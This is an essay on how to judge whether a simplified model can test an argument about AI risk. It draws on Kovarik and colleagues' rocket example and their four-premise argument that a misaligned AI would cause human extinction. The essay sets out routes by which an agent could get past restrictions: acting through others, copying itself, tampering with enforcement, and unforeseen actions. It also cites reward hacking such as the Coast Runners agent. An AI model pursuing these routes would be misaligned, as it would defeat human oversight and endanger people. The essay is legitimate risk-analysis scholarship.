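# Which properties a model needs to evaluate an argument about AI risk, and when simplified models mislead

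## Why a model must be able to express the argument it tests

A model is a simplified stand-in that people study in order to learn about something else, which is the model's target. A street map is a model of a town, and a set of equations for the spread of an infection is a model of an epidemic. In the debate about AI risk (the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale) the target mostly does not exist yet, and an experiment on the real thing could bring about the harm in question. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that unless one is already confident that AI could not wipe out humanity, nobody should test that hypothesis by trying it, and that even indirect evidence typically requires somebody to build powerful AI first. So people turn to models, of which the debate has several kinds:

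- A game sets out players, their possible moves and what each player stands to gain, and the modeller works out what sensible players would do.
- A growth equation follows a quantity such as research output over time, to see whether it levels off or runs away.
- A probability tree breaks a catastrophe into steps, assigns each step a probability and multiplies them.
- An event tree branches forward from one triggering event, while a fault tree traces an unwanted event back to its causes, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines the two.
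- A Bayesian network links variables by conditional probabilities, so that evidence about one of them shifts the estimates for the others.
- A simulated world, such as a grid of squares or a video game, contains an artificial agent whose behaviour researchers watch.
- A staged experiment puts a real AI system into an arranged situation and treats its behaviour as a guide to other systems or other situations.

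(Engineers also call a trained AI system a "model". In the sense used here, such a system is a model only when somebody studies it to learn about something beyond it.)

A model's verdict is its answer to the question under study, such as that the rocket misses or that growth becomes explosive. Every model contains idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods or omissions that keep it usable. Models of AI risk need many of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that current methods cannot handle as many variables and interactions as the subject requires. Assessors mostly can't say in advance how a general-purpose AI system might fail in an open-ended setting, whereas nuclear and aerospace engineers usually can for the systems they work on.

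All models are unrealistic, so calling one unrealistic is a weak objection. A stronger objection is that the model leaves out what the argument is about. If someone argues that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a motionless Moon cannot test that argument, however carefully the rest is built. Such an omission is easy to miss when the argument is less simple, but there is a method for checking.

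### The argument and the hypothesis

The method comes from Kovarik and Mattsson's *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?* (2024), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that covers some of the same ground as the paper on extinction. They borrow their rocket setting from *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but use it to make a different point. In the dialogue, a character explains that her team cannot yet aim at a particular lunar crater because it is still working out how to describe curved trajectories mathematically.

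In the story, Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob doubts it. He does not claim to know what the rocket will do, but he can think of many reasons it might fail, and he offers a simple one. The rocket points at the Moon and cannot steer after launch, but the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. Alice agrees that this makes sense but says it does not yet prove the rocket will miss. Bob concedes that a fast enough rocket would arrive before the Moon had moved away. They agree to build a model to find out.

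They have agreed to test Bob's argument that the rocket will miss, rather than the hypothesis itself. To test the hypothesis properly, they would have to consider everything that could affect the flight, including fuel chemistry and the satellites along the way. Bob's argument mentions none of this, so a model of the argument can leave it all out. If the rocket is bad enough, there will be many separate reasons why it must miss, and Bob can pick whichever is easiest to check.

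Testing a single argument doesn't settle whether Alice's rocket will reach the Moon. If the model shows that the rocket is fast enough, Bob's argument fails, but the rocket may still explode on the pad. If the model supports Bob, Alice has good reason to expect a miss, but Kovarik and Mattsson list ways the rocket might still land: extraordinary luck, aliens who teleport it there, or a universe in which the Moon is a powerful magnet for rockets. These examples are far-fetched, but people who start from very different expectations can always attribute their remaining doubt to something the argument did not cover. Kovarik and Mattsson accept that testing arguments one at a time is unlikely to bring such people to agreement on a hard topic, but they think it is better than nothing.

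The same distinction applies to arguments about AI. Refuting one argument for catastrophe does not show that AI is safe, and confirming one step of such an argument does not show that catastrophe follows. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress the second point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They sketch a chain from a hazardous AI process to real-world effects, wider spread, failed intervention, civilisation-scale catastrophe, failed recovery and a permanent end state, and they ask for a separate argument for each of its six links. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption supports the early links but gives little support to the last ones, because human populations are scattered, live in different circumstances and may adapt.

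### From premises to conditions

Bob's one-line argument is too vague to model, so the method begins by splitting it into premises. For each premise one then looks for the process that it relies on, and requires that the model be able to represent that process. In the rocket case the result looks like this:

| Premise | What the model must be able to represent |
|---|---|
| A1. At launch, the rocket points at the Moon. | N1. The direction of the rocket relative to the Moon |
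| A2. The Moon moves. | N2. A Moon whose position changes |
| A3. By the time the rocket could reach the Moon's original position, the Moon will be gone. | N3. How long the rocket takes to get there, and how long the Moon takes to move away |

N1 to N3 are necessary conditions. A model that lacks any of them cannot inform the evaluation of this argument, so one can discard it without running it. The list is useful only for ruling models out. Kovarik and Mattsson do not have a general procedure for finding a model that is good enough, only a vague guess that such a procedure would involve abstractions.

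Very different models can meet all three conditions. A flat, two-dimensional drawing with the Earth as a line at the bottom and the Moon sliding along parallel to it would meet them, and so would a full simulation of the solar system under Newtonian physics. The drawing is false in nearly every respect, but this need not matter for Bob's argument. Kovarik and Mattsson note that rocket engineers seem mostly to leave relativity out of their calculations, since they want a model that is accurate enough for the job rather than the most accurate one.

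Kovarik and colleagues add a requirement, NC0, that applies whatever the argument is: whoever made or chose the model must at least have tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the target. For example, they should not invent a speed for the Moon. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate NC0 with chess, which in its game-theoretic form is an excellent model of two people playing chess but a poor model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. The pieces and rules are the same in both cases, and only what someone claims the board represents is different. NC0 therefore concerns how people arrived at the model, and cannot be checked by examining the model alone.

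All this assumes that we test an argument by what Kovarik and Mattsson call straightforward evaluation. This means modelling the processes the argument describes, putting in the data and reading off the result, without trying anything clever.

The rule also applies to experiments, because an animal or an AI system in a laboratory can lack the crucial process just as an equation or a diagram can. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, on the blog Cold Takes, give a deliberately extreme example. Some aliens learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years, and wonder whether the humans will conquer them. They can experiment on mice, but it is hard to think of an experiment from which they would learn much, and they would probably do better to speculate. The same passage is considerably more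 hopeful about experiments on small AI systems, though it takes the analogy more seriously than most machine-learning researchers seem to.

### The rocket in numbers

Kovarik and his co-authors leave the rocket as a sketch, but the arithmetic is short and shows more than the sketch does. Let the rocket fly in a straight line at constant speed *v*, with no gravity, aimed at the centre of the Moon. The distance *d* is 384,400 km. The Moon moves at right angles to the line of flight at a speed *u* of 1.02 km/s, and its radius *R* is 1,737 km. The flight takes a time *d/v*, and in that time the Moon shifts sideways by

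*s = u × d / v*.

Now compare three models.

In the first model, the Moon stands still, so *u* and the shift are both zero, and a rocket pointed at the Moon hits it at every speed. This model meets N1, since the rocket can point at the Moon or away from it, but it fails N2. Bob cannot win in this model, whatever data anyone puts in.

In the second model, the Moon moves but is a point with no size. The rocket hits only if the shift is exactly zero, but the shift is more than zero at any finite speed. So the rocket always misses, and this time Alice cannot win.

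The third model gives the moving Moon its real size. The rocket hits if the Moon's centre has shifted by no more than one radius, which means that

*v ≥ u × d / R = 1.02 × 384,400 / 1,737 ≈ 226 km/s*.

| Rocket speed | Flight time | Shift of a moving Moon | Fixed Moon | Moving point | Moving Moon, real size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 km/s | 9.5 hours | 35,000 km | hit | miss | miss |
| 100 km/s | 64 minutes | 3,920 km | hit | miss | miss |
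| 226 km/s | 28 minutes | 1,735 km | hit | miss | hit, barely |
| 300 km/s | 21 minutes | 1,307 km | hit | miss | hit |

The speed in the top row is roughly Earth's escape speed, the speed an unpowered object needs at the surface to leave Earth for good. The Moon moves about twenty of its own radii before a rocket at that speed arrives. Bob's argument is therefore sound unless Alice has a rocket some twenty times faster, which would cover the distance in the 28 minutes the Moon takes to move one radius.

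The second model has a rocket with a direction and a Moon that moves, and it keeps track of time, so it meets N1, N2 and N3. It is still uninformative, as Kovarik and colleagues observe of a nearly identical drawing in their paper, because whether the rocket hits also depends on the Moon's size. This is why the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The fault is harder to spot because the model gives the correct verdict for any ordinary rocket. But it would give the same verdict for a rocket at 300 km/s, where it is wrong, so its correct verdict at 11.2 km/s provides no evidence. The argument depends on the rocket's speed, yet speed makes no difference to the outcome in the first two models. One can check for this warning sign without knowing which feature is missing.

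The method missed this feature because premise A3 doesn't spell out what it means for the Moon to be "gone". An object is gone from a place only when all of it has left, and a point has left as soon as it moves at all. If Bob had written that the Moon's centre will have moved by more than its radius, the method would have produced a fourth condition, that the Moon must have a size, and would have ruled out the second model as well as the first. So the method can miss a condition when a premise is not explicit enough. Kovarik and colleagues make a similar point in the method's favour, that it makes missing features easier to notice so that they can be added.

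The third model's other omissions do not matter for Bob's argument. The formula determines a hit by where the Moon is when the rocket crosses the Moon's original position. The exact condition, which uses the closest approach of the two bodies, lowers the threshold by about two metres per second. Launching from the Earth's surface instead of its centre shortens the trip by about 6,400 km and lowers the threshold to about 222 km/s. Earth's gravity is a bigger omission. It continually slows a rocket that leaves at escape speed and then coasts, so the trip takes about two days instead of nine and a half hours. The Moon moves further in that time, so including gravity makes the miss wider.

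Invented data can do more damage than any of these. If somebody makes up a lunar speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold in the third model falls to 2.2 km/s, and Alice's rocket hits the Moon comfortably at escape speed. The model still meets N1 to N3 and still has a Moon of the right size, and only NC0 rules it out.

### What the method leaves open

Kovarik and Mattsson acknowledge that the conditions depend heavily on how the argument is phrased. If Bob says only that "the rocket will miss because the Moon moves", the only condition is that the model must contain a Moon that can move. Conditions on the rocket's direction and the time of flight appear only when he splits the claim into three. An opponent could therefore object that anyone making an argument can lengthen the list of conditions at will, and so disqualify any model whose result they dislike. Kovarik and colleagues reply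 that they expect the conditions they found for their own extinction argument to carry over to a range of other arguments for the same claim. This is reasonable, but they state it only as a belief, and checking it would require writing out the other arguments.

The properties a model needs can depend on how "extinction" is defined. In the online discussion of *Extinction Risks from AI*, one commenter objected to studying literal extinction because it depends on matters that are very hard to reason about, such as whether aliens would trade resources for human minds. Kovarik answered that the ideas do not depend on that choice, since the aim is to ask which properties a model must have, not to settle whether the arguments succeed. A further comment argued that if "extinction" means that literally everyone dies, an AI indifferent to people might still keep some alive because another AI, met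 in the distant future, would pay for them. A model would then have to represent such bargaining, and one that could not would fail in the same way as the model with the static Moon. The commenter suggested redefining extinction to cover any outcome in which humans are powerless and their fate rests with an AI that cares about nothing they care about. Kovarik is right that the method works for either definition, but the resulting list of conditions changes, so anyone who uses the list has to say which definition they mean.

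A related weakness, which gets less attention, is that the method can find processes that the premises rely on but not one that the arguer forgot. Bob's three premises do not mention steering. In the post, Alice confirms beforehand that the rocket has none; in the paper's shorter dialogue, the subject never comes up. If the rocket had small thrusters, all three premises could be true and it could still correct its course and land. Alice could also aim ahead of the Moon. In the straight-line model, at a speed of 11.2 km/s, aiming about five degrees ahead is enough for a hit. A1 would then be false, which confirms that Bob's argument was only about this rocket and the way it was aimed.

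The claim covers only straightforward evaluation, and Kovarik and Mattsson expect most disagreement with their post to come from different readings of that phrase. They add a general disclaimer that one can perhaps do better by changing the argument first. The obvious change is to split it into parts. Bob and Alice could check A1 by sighting along the rocket, for which a model with a motionless Moon is adequate, and A2 by looking at the sky on two evenings. For A3, they could calculate the rocket's travel time in one model and the time the Moon takes to move one radius in another, then compare the two. No single model would need to contain everything. This works because the rocket doesn't affect how the Moon moves. If the Moon could move to avoid the rocket, neither time could be calculated without the other. Kovarik and colleagues hope the same approach can work for AI risk, provided that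 the question splits into independent sub-problems. That condition may be hard to meet, since an AI system and the people who oversee it respond to each other.

Straightforward evaluation also needs data, which sometimes don't exist. Sienicki and Sienicki write the problem of controlling AI as a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them, both of which change over time. This represents their concern that capability is growing faster than control. But neither quantity has an agreed scale, so nobody can subtract one from the other. They treat the gap as conceptual shorthand, and add that even a widening gap would not show that control is inadequate, because the existing margin might be ample.

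It is possible to find fault with an argument without modelling it. If Alice launches and the rocket lands, then something in Bob's reasoning was wrong, whatever the models gave. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* explains that people who are sure a valid argument's conclusion is false can infer that a premise is false, just as people who accept the premises must accept the conclusion. Kovarik and Mattsson accept this inference as legitimate but set it outside their method. The inference does not show which premise is false, and it is only as good as the grounds for rejecting the conclusion. Those grounds are excellent after a successful landing, but there is no comparable observation when the conclusion is that AI will cause a catastrophe at some later date. A person who infers a false premise in that case is relying on the prior opinion that was in dispute.

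Kovarik and Mattsson report that when they review papers and comment on early research projects, they see researchers draw strong conclusions about some X from a model that cannot express a process X depends on. They think this is most likely when the argument is left implicit, or when someone uses a model made for one purpose to support a broader claim. The post gives no concrete cases, which they regret, so the claim rests for now on their experience. They are confident that the idea matters, but much less confident that they have found the right words for it.

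One reader, Nathan Helm-Burger, agreed. He suggested that people who forecast the future state which model applies if A and B both hold, which applies if only A does, and which cases have no model yet, and then discuss how likely each case is. Instead, he sees people with a favourite model learn that it holds only under A and B, insist that this is the most likely case, and go back to refining the details. His suggestion would matter a good deal if Kovarik and Mattsson are right about the most contentious conclusion they draw from their method, that basically every formal model AI researchers have considered lacks processes on which the arguments for AI risk depend.

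## What a model must contain to test the argument for extinction from misaligned AI

To check whether existing models lack these processes, we need an argument for AI risk with its premises written out, such as the one Kovarik and colleagues provide. It concludes that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its designers did not intend, would wipe out humanity if it were powerful enough. They list what a model would need in order to test this argument, as in the rocket example. They also argue, less convincingly, that extinction by AI might be a real danger that existing scientific methods cannot detect, because a model with everything on the list may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about, and experiments on powerful AI may be dangerous.

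The argument covers only accidents, in which people develop or deploy a powerful AI agent whose goals turn out to differ from what they intended. It excludes deliberate misuse and harm from the way society as a whole adopts AI. Kovarik and his co-authors also assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation (searching for whatever scores highest by a given goal). This means they don't have to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and they take no view on whether such an agent is realistic.

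### Goodhart's law taken to the extreme

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, originally said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Suppose a ministry ranks schools by exam results. Schools may teach better at first, but once the easy improvements run out, the simplest way to move up the ranking is to drill pupils on old papers or keep weak pupils out of the exam.

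Kovarik and colleagues extend this to human survival. Their hypothesis, the "weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", is that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. It is weak because it concerns only the limit. The amount of optimisation that would be fatal could differ from goal to goal, and could be far beyond what anything people build will ever reach. They do not offer a quantitative version, which would have to give this amount and explain how it depends on the goal. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, an overview of Kovarik's posts on the subject, points out that someone can therefore accept the weak version and still doubt that AI is dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak version is true, and they deliberately define it loosely.

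(Other researchers use "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. By that usage extinction would be a strong case.)

In the online discussion of the paper, Kovarik explained that he kept to literal extinction because a threshold such as a billion deaths would include accidents after which people still control their future. He said the usual term, "existential risk", would include futures in which humanity survives but does more harm than good.

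### Four premises and their conditions

Kovarik and his co-authors regard their argument as representative of existing ones, but don't claim it is new or the best. In the table, "environment" means the real or simulated world in which the AI agent acts.

| Premise | Reason | Condition on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Attempts to specify human values fully will be imperfect. | Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" rest on abstractions that are hard to express in terms of physics. | NC1. Whatever stands for such concepts is not a basic element of the model. |
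| A2. Unless something constrains the agent, a mis-specified goal gives it reasons to disrupt its environment. | An agent can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. | NC2. The agent can modify or dismantle virtually any part of the environment. |
| A3. Such disruption, taken to the extreme, would cause human extinction. | People depend on their bodies and their surroundings. | NC3. Some outcomes stand for human extinction. |
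| A4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail by default. | The real world offers ample ways round them. | NC4. The model contains at least one of four routes past a restriction. |

An old example from the literature illustrates the first three premises. People ask an AI to maximise the number of smiling humans, and it finds that microscopic pictures of smiling humans score even better (A1). Making these pictures takes material, which the Earth can supply (A2). People cannot live on an Earth that the AI has turned into pictures (A3). Under A3, the AI may also have a reason to remove people before they interfere, because people object to large disruptions even when they could survive them.

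A1 concerns designers who fail to give an AI the goals they intended. One commenter on the paper pointed out that designers could also succeed in giving an AI goals they should never have chosen, a danger A1 does not cover.

The conditions are easier to understand through models that fail them. A model whose agent has two actions called "help" and "harm" fails NC1, because the hard part of A1 is working out which actions are harmful. Gather Town, a virtual venue for online conferences, fails NC2 because its many objects are inert. The boat-racing game Coast Runners fails NC3 because, although a boat crash could be read as the captain's death, one death is not extinction.

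The four routes in A4, with the feature that each one requires, are these:

- The agent acts through others, such as people, organisations or economic pressures. The model must contain other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly to what the agent does (NC4.1).
- It acts through tools, successors or copies of itself. The model must allow it to make copies (NC4.2).
- It interferes with whatever enforces the restriction. The restriction must be part of the environment, and not a rule imposed from outside (NC4.3).
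- It does something nobody foresaw. The environment must contain processes that the agent's designer does not know about (NC4.4).

The argument has the form *A1 and A2 and A3 and (A4.1 or A4.2 or A4.3 or A4.4)*. NC4 requires only one of the four routes because one open route is enough to make A4 true. That is enough for a model that might support the argument, but not for one that might refute it by showing that A4 is false. If a model contains only the copying route, and the restrictions hold, then copying has failed in that model but the other three routes remain untested. Refuting A1 requires less, because the argument depends on every premise joined by "and". Showing that people can specify their values perfectly would refute A1 and therefore the whole argument, and a model for that purpose would not need to contain extinction. The list therefore suits someone who wants to confirm the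 argument in a single model, rather than someone who wants to refute it.

### Accuracy, solvability and chess

Two further conditions apply to any argument. One of them, NC0, requires the modeller to try to be accurate. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a world exactly like ours except that advanced AI agents are impossible to build. This model meets NC1 to NC4, but it fails NC0 even if such agents really are impossible, because nobody knows that they are, and anyone who assumed it was not trying to be accurate.

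The other general condition is FS, roughly short for "formally solvable". For each goal one might give the agent, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find a near-optimal strategy and prove that it is one. Some forms of poker meet FS, and so do simple Markov decision processes, which are mathematical descriptions of step-by-step choices where the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The real world fails FS, and so would a simulation of it that ran on Newtonian physics. Unlike the other conditions, FS is not necessary, because people can still run experiments in a model that fails it, even though rigorous proof is impossible there.

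The chess example shows how easily a model can appear to meet all the conditions when it does not. Chess is an accurate model of two players, but that model contains no deaths. Reading the game as a medieval war adds deaths but makes the model inaccurate. Someone who defends the model's accuracy under the first reading and then draws conclusions about war under the second has changed the model partway through the argument. They can avoid this by choosing one reading and checking every condition against it.

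The same switch is possible with models of AI. A researcher can say that a simple game exactly describes certain payoffs, and also that it illustrates what a superintelligent machine would do. The first statement may be true without supporting the second.

### Five environments

The paper gives the verdicts below on the Earth in Minecraft and the perfect simulation, and some of those on Diplomacy and the Game of Life. The remaining verdicts follow from the paper's definitions.

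| Environment | Meets | Fails, and why |
|---|---|---|
| A gridworld, in which an agent moves between squares, one of them labelled "extinction" | NC3, FS | NC1: "extinction" is a basic element. NC2: the squares and walls are inert. NC4: there are no other agents and no copies, the limits come from outside the grid, and the designer knows every rule. |
| A model of the Earth built in Minecraft, a video game made of movable blocks | NC1, NC2, NC3 | NC4: it offers none of the four routes. FS: it is too complicated to solve. |
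| Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest, against clever human players | NC4, through other agents | NC1: what the players compete for is a basic element. NC2: nobody can dismantle the board. NC3: no outcome stands for extinction. FS: nobody can prove which strategy is near-optimal against people. |
| The Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a fixed rule | NC2, and NC4 through copying | NC3: no pattern stands for humanity, which also leaves NC1 with nothing to apply to. FS: no general procedure can predict what every pattern will eventually do. |
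| A perfect simulation of the Earth, people included | NC1 to NC4 | FS: it is as hard to analyse as the Earth. |

The table omits NC0 because whether an environment meets it depends on why someone chose that environment. People made Diplomacy and Minecraft as games, and the gridworld is only an illustration, so all three would fail NC0 as models of AI risk.

The perfect simulation would fail NC1 if the people in it cared only about the value of a single variable, and it would fail NC3 if it covered a distant part of the universe with no people in it. Kovarik and his co-authors use cases like these to show that none of the conditions NC1 to NC4 is redundant, since for each one they find an environment that fails only that one. They admit that some of the cases are contrived, and that NC1 is closely related to NC2 and NC4.

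None of the environments they use for this purpose meets FS. The gridworld is the only environment in the table that does. It is also the only one whose designer could prevent extinction with a single instruction to stay off the labelled square.

### From complexity to "invisible to science"

Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be invisible to existing methods. Their argument has three premises, all of which they hedge: each condition a model must meet makes it more complicated, a model that meets them all will be too complicated for rigorous proof, and the alternative, experiment, may require building ever more powerful AI.

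The first premise is stronger for some conditions than for others. A model can meet NC3 with as little as one labelled square. NC4 can also be easy to meet, since the paper notes that adding a "copy self" action to a game is enough for NC4.2. Such additions do little to make a model more realistic, so NC0 has to exclude the superficial ones, and NC0 is the vaguest condition on the list.

NC1 is the expensive one, as a small calculation shows. It is a stripped-down relative of a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which the paper cites for the idea that leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic. Suppose people need food, water and clean air, and an AI divides nine units of resources among the three. If any of them gets nothing, everyone dies. Somebody forgets about air and tells the AI to maximise food plus water:

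*maximise f + w, where f + w + a = 9 and no amount is negative.*

The highest possible score is 9, and every way of reaching it sets *a* to zero, which means extinction in this model. But anyone who can write the model down can also see that it includes *a*, and can tell the AI to maximise the smallest of the three amounts instead. The answer is then three units of each, and everyone lives. So the model shows that an omission can be fatal, but not that people would have any trouble avoiding it, which is what A1 is about. To test A1, a model would need to include things that people value but that the person writing the goal cannot look up in the model's definition.

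One could arrange this by having somebody write the goal without seeing how the model works. For NC4.4, the paper similarly suggests that the modeller hide some of the environment's workings from the agent's designer. This ignorance is artificial, though, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether it resembles the real difficulty of saying what we want.

The second premise, that complexity defeats proof, is often true, but not always. The Game of Life has rules that fit in a few lines, yet no general method can predict its long-run behaviour. Conversely, computer scientists essentially solved a two-player form of poker in 2015, although it has more than 10^14 decision points. FS also requires more than a proof of the hypothesis would need. In the example with food, water and air, the proof that air falls to zero works without anyone knowing how the AI splits the rest between food and water. Physicists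 likewise rule out perpetual motion machines without examining each design. A proof about extinction might similarly show that all strategies that score well share some feature, without finding the best of them, and the paper contains no theorem that excludes this.

Nobody should test extinction directly, but people can study some of the argument's premises in systems far too weak to be dangerous. In Coast Runners, an AI agent learned to go round in circles because that scored better than racing. The paper also cites a collection of cases in which AI followed its instructions literally but missed their intent, and an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that measured how strongly Goodhart's law affects one machine-learning system. All of this evidence bears on A1, and tests of more capable systems and incidents involving them add to it.

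The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, so no experiment at a finite level of optimisation could refute its weak version, however dangerous the system. If an AI pursues some goal very hard and everybody survives, a defender of the weak version can always reply that the AI did not push hard enough. This problem comes from stating the hypothesis as a limit, not from the complexity of models, and a quantitative version would avoid it.

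A more modest conclusion does survive. Kovarik writes in a summary of the paper that AI and computer science, with their usual methods, would have been unlikely to find evidence of the risk even if the law held in the real world. If so, nobody should be reassured because these fields haven't proved there is a danger. Suppose someone puts the odds of danger at 1 to 9. If the proof would be missing whether or not the danger is real, its absence should neither raise nor lower those odds. The same reasoning undercuts the complaint that nobody has proved AI safe.

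### Solving the argument in parts

Kovarik and colleagues hope that the question can be split up, and there is some support for this. Parts of it have turned out to be solvable in simple models, and Goodhart's law is the best example.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, analyses a model in which an AI optimises a score *U = V + X*, where *V* is the true value of an option and *X* is an independent error. If *V* and *X* are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread, an option with a score of *u* has an expected true value of *u*/2, so options with higher scores are still better on average. If the error has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the expected true value of those options falls back to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise prove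 that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure.

These theorems are sound and address a real part of the problem, and the post's model easily meets FS. But in the model's worst case, the AI searches very hard and ends up with an ordinary option, which is disappointing but not deadly. For extinction, the options that score best would have to be far worse than average, and this cannot happen in expectation while the error is independent of the true value. One reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised its use of actual mathematics but objected to this independence assumption, arguing that people usually worry about measures that behave differently in different domains. Dropping the assumption makes the model more relevant but the proof harder, which is the trade-off Kovarik and his co-authors describe.

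A second approach joins separate results into a chain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) begins with the errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation that keep trained AI systems from satisfying their objective perfectly, so that even a flawless specification would not ensure that the system pursues the intended goal. Good specifications are also difficult to write, so there will be a gap between what the developer intended and what the system does. Mathematical results show that strong optimisation can turn such a gap into serious failure. According to the paper, the risk is contained if optimisation is limited, and otherwise leads to loss of control, because acquiring resources and power helps with almost any goal. This is a different argument for A1, because it does not depend on human values being hard to define. It stops at loss of control, however, and Sienicki and Sienicki would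 require separate arguments for the remaining steps to permanent extinction.

Any such chain of models is weakest where the models connect. In the argument from A1 to A4, people have several roles. They hold the values that the designers fail to specify, they die if the environment changes too much, they may resist, and the agent may act through them. If separate models cover these roles, none of them will show people noticing an early disruption and tightening the restrictions, or failing to notice because the AI has made itself useful. Kovarik and his co-authors leave open the empirical question of whether the parts are independent enough to model separately.

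Correction during use raises the same problem. Instead of fixing a goal once, developers can make the AI uncertain about its objective or keep updating the goal from human feedback. The paper's reply is that the updating process can itself become a target. An AI continually trained on human approval will, in the long run, maximise human approval, which is another imperfect measure. This seems right in the limit, but in practice it matters whether people would catch and correct the problem before then, and a hypothesis about the limit cannot help answer that.

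### Whether the argument is testable

Critics might take "invisible to science" as an admission that the argument is unscientific. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.

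The charge of contradiction does not apply to A1 to A4. The agent in that argument may fully understand what its designers meant, but they gave it the wrong goal, and greater intelligence makes it better at pursuing that goal. The charge of untestability is more serious, and it is correct for the weak version if experiment is the only test.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their critics say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world, and they answer that there is no standard argument to respond to. A reader replied that it is unfair to insist in advance that only empirical evidence counts. Both objections have merit. A1 to A4 at least give skeptics a definite argument to respond to, and defenders of the argument can now ask anyone who rejects the conclusion which premise is false. An improved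 method of specifying goals would count against A1, and restrictions that held against very capable systems would count against A4. But this only works if defenders keep to these four premises instead of replacing any that starts to look false.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach a harsher verdict from a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They argue that these scenarios can't be proven or disproven, only assessed for plausibility. They find many bold claims with little support, and very little on infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, which any such future would have to come from. The extinction argument fits this description, since it includes an agent, an environment and some restrictions, but no company that decides to build the agent and no government that might stop it. NC1 to NC4 cannot reveal this gap, because the method derives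 its conditions from what the argument mentions. The paper that sets out these conditions concedes something similar, that its claims lack grounding in other relevant fields, especially philosophy and economics.

A different argument for caution would produce a different list of conditions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises one by Alex Flint in four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, uncoordinated deployment for profit increases the risk, and prudence calls for precaution. A model of Flint's argument would need rival developers, profits and a balance of power that can shift quickly, but not human values that are hard to define or a world that an agent can take apart. This does not contradict Kovarik's belief that the conditions carry over to other arguments that nearly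 any goal is fatal, because Flint is arguing for precaution instead. But a model could therefore meet none of NC1 to NC4 and still be worth consulting about AI risk.

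## When a model is adequate for its purpose

The conditions in the last two sections can rule out a model for a particular argument, but they can't show that a model is good enough for anything. Every model contains deliberate falsehoods, including the models people rightly rely on, so the standard for adequacy can't be how accurately and completely a model describes its target.

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz published a paper in *Science* against overconfidence in computer simulations. They objected to the words "verification" and "validation", which suggest that somebody has proved a model's assumptions true. They argued that nobody can do this with certainty, and that a model's good record does not guarantee good results in future. They preferred to say that matching observations partially "confirm" a model.

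In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true. People usually know from the start that a model is false, so it makes little sense to look for evidence that it is true. Doing so can also be harmful, because users who think a good match with observations makes the model generally credible will also trust results that its idealisations have distorted.

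Climate scientists already sometimes judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than by whether it is true. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes several leading climate models that gave unusually high values for climate sensitivity, which measures how strongly the temperature near Earth's surface responds to greenhouse gases. The values fell outside a range that had been stable for decades, although the models had excellent pedigrees and did well on many tests. Scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating some other variables.

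One objection to Parker's view is that scientists sometimes just want an accurate picture, with no further use in mind. She answers that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. Her reply is fair, but it makes her view hard to refute, since any aim can count as a purpose.

### Success once and success reliably

Parker gives two definitions, in which *M* is a model or other tool and *P* is a purpose, meaning a goal:

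- *M* is adequate for *P* in an instance of use *I* if and only if using *M* in *I* results in the achievement of *P*.
- *M* is adequate for *P* in a context of use *C* if and only if, in *C*-type instances of use, the users of *M* are very likely to achieve *P*.

How likely "very likely" has to be depends on the case, including how much the purpose matters.

A model can meet the definition for a single instance by luck. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether human greenhouse gas emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if she would often reach wrong conclusions when using it in the same way to explain other changes in the climate.

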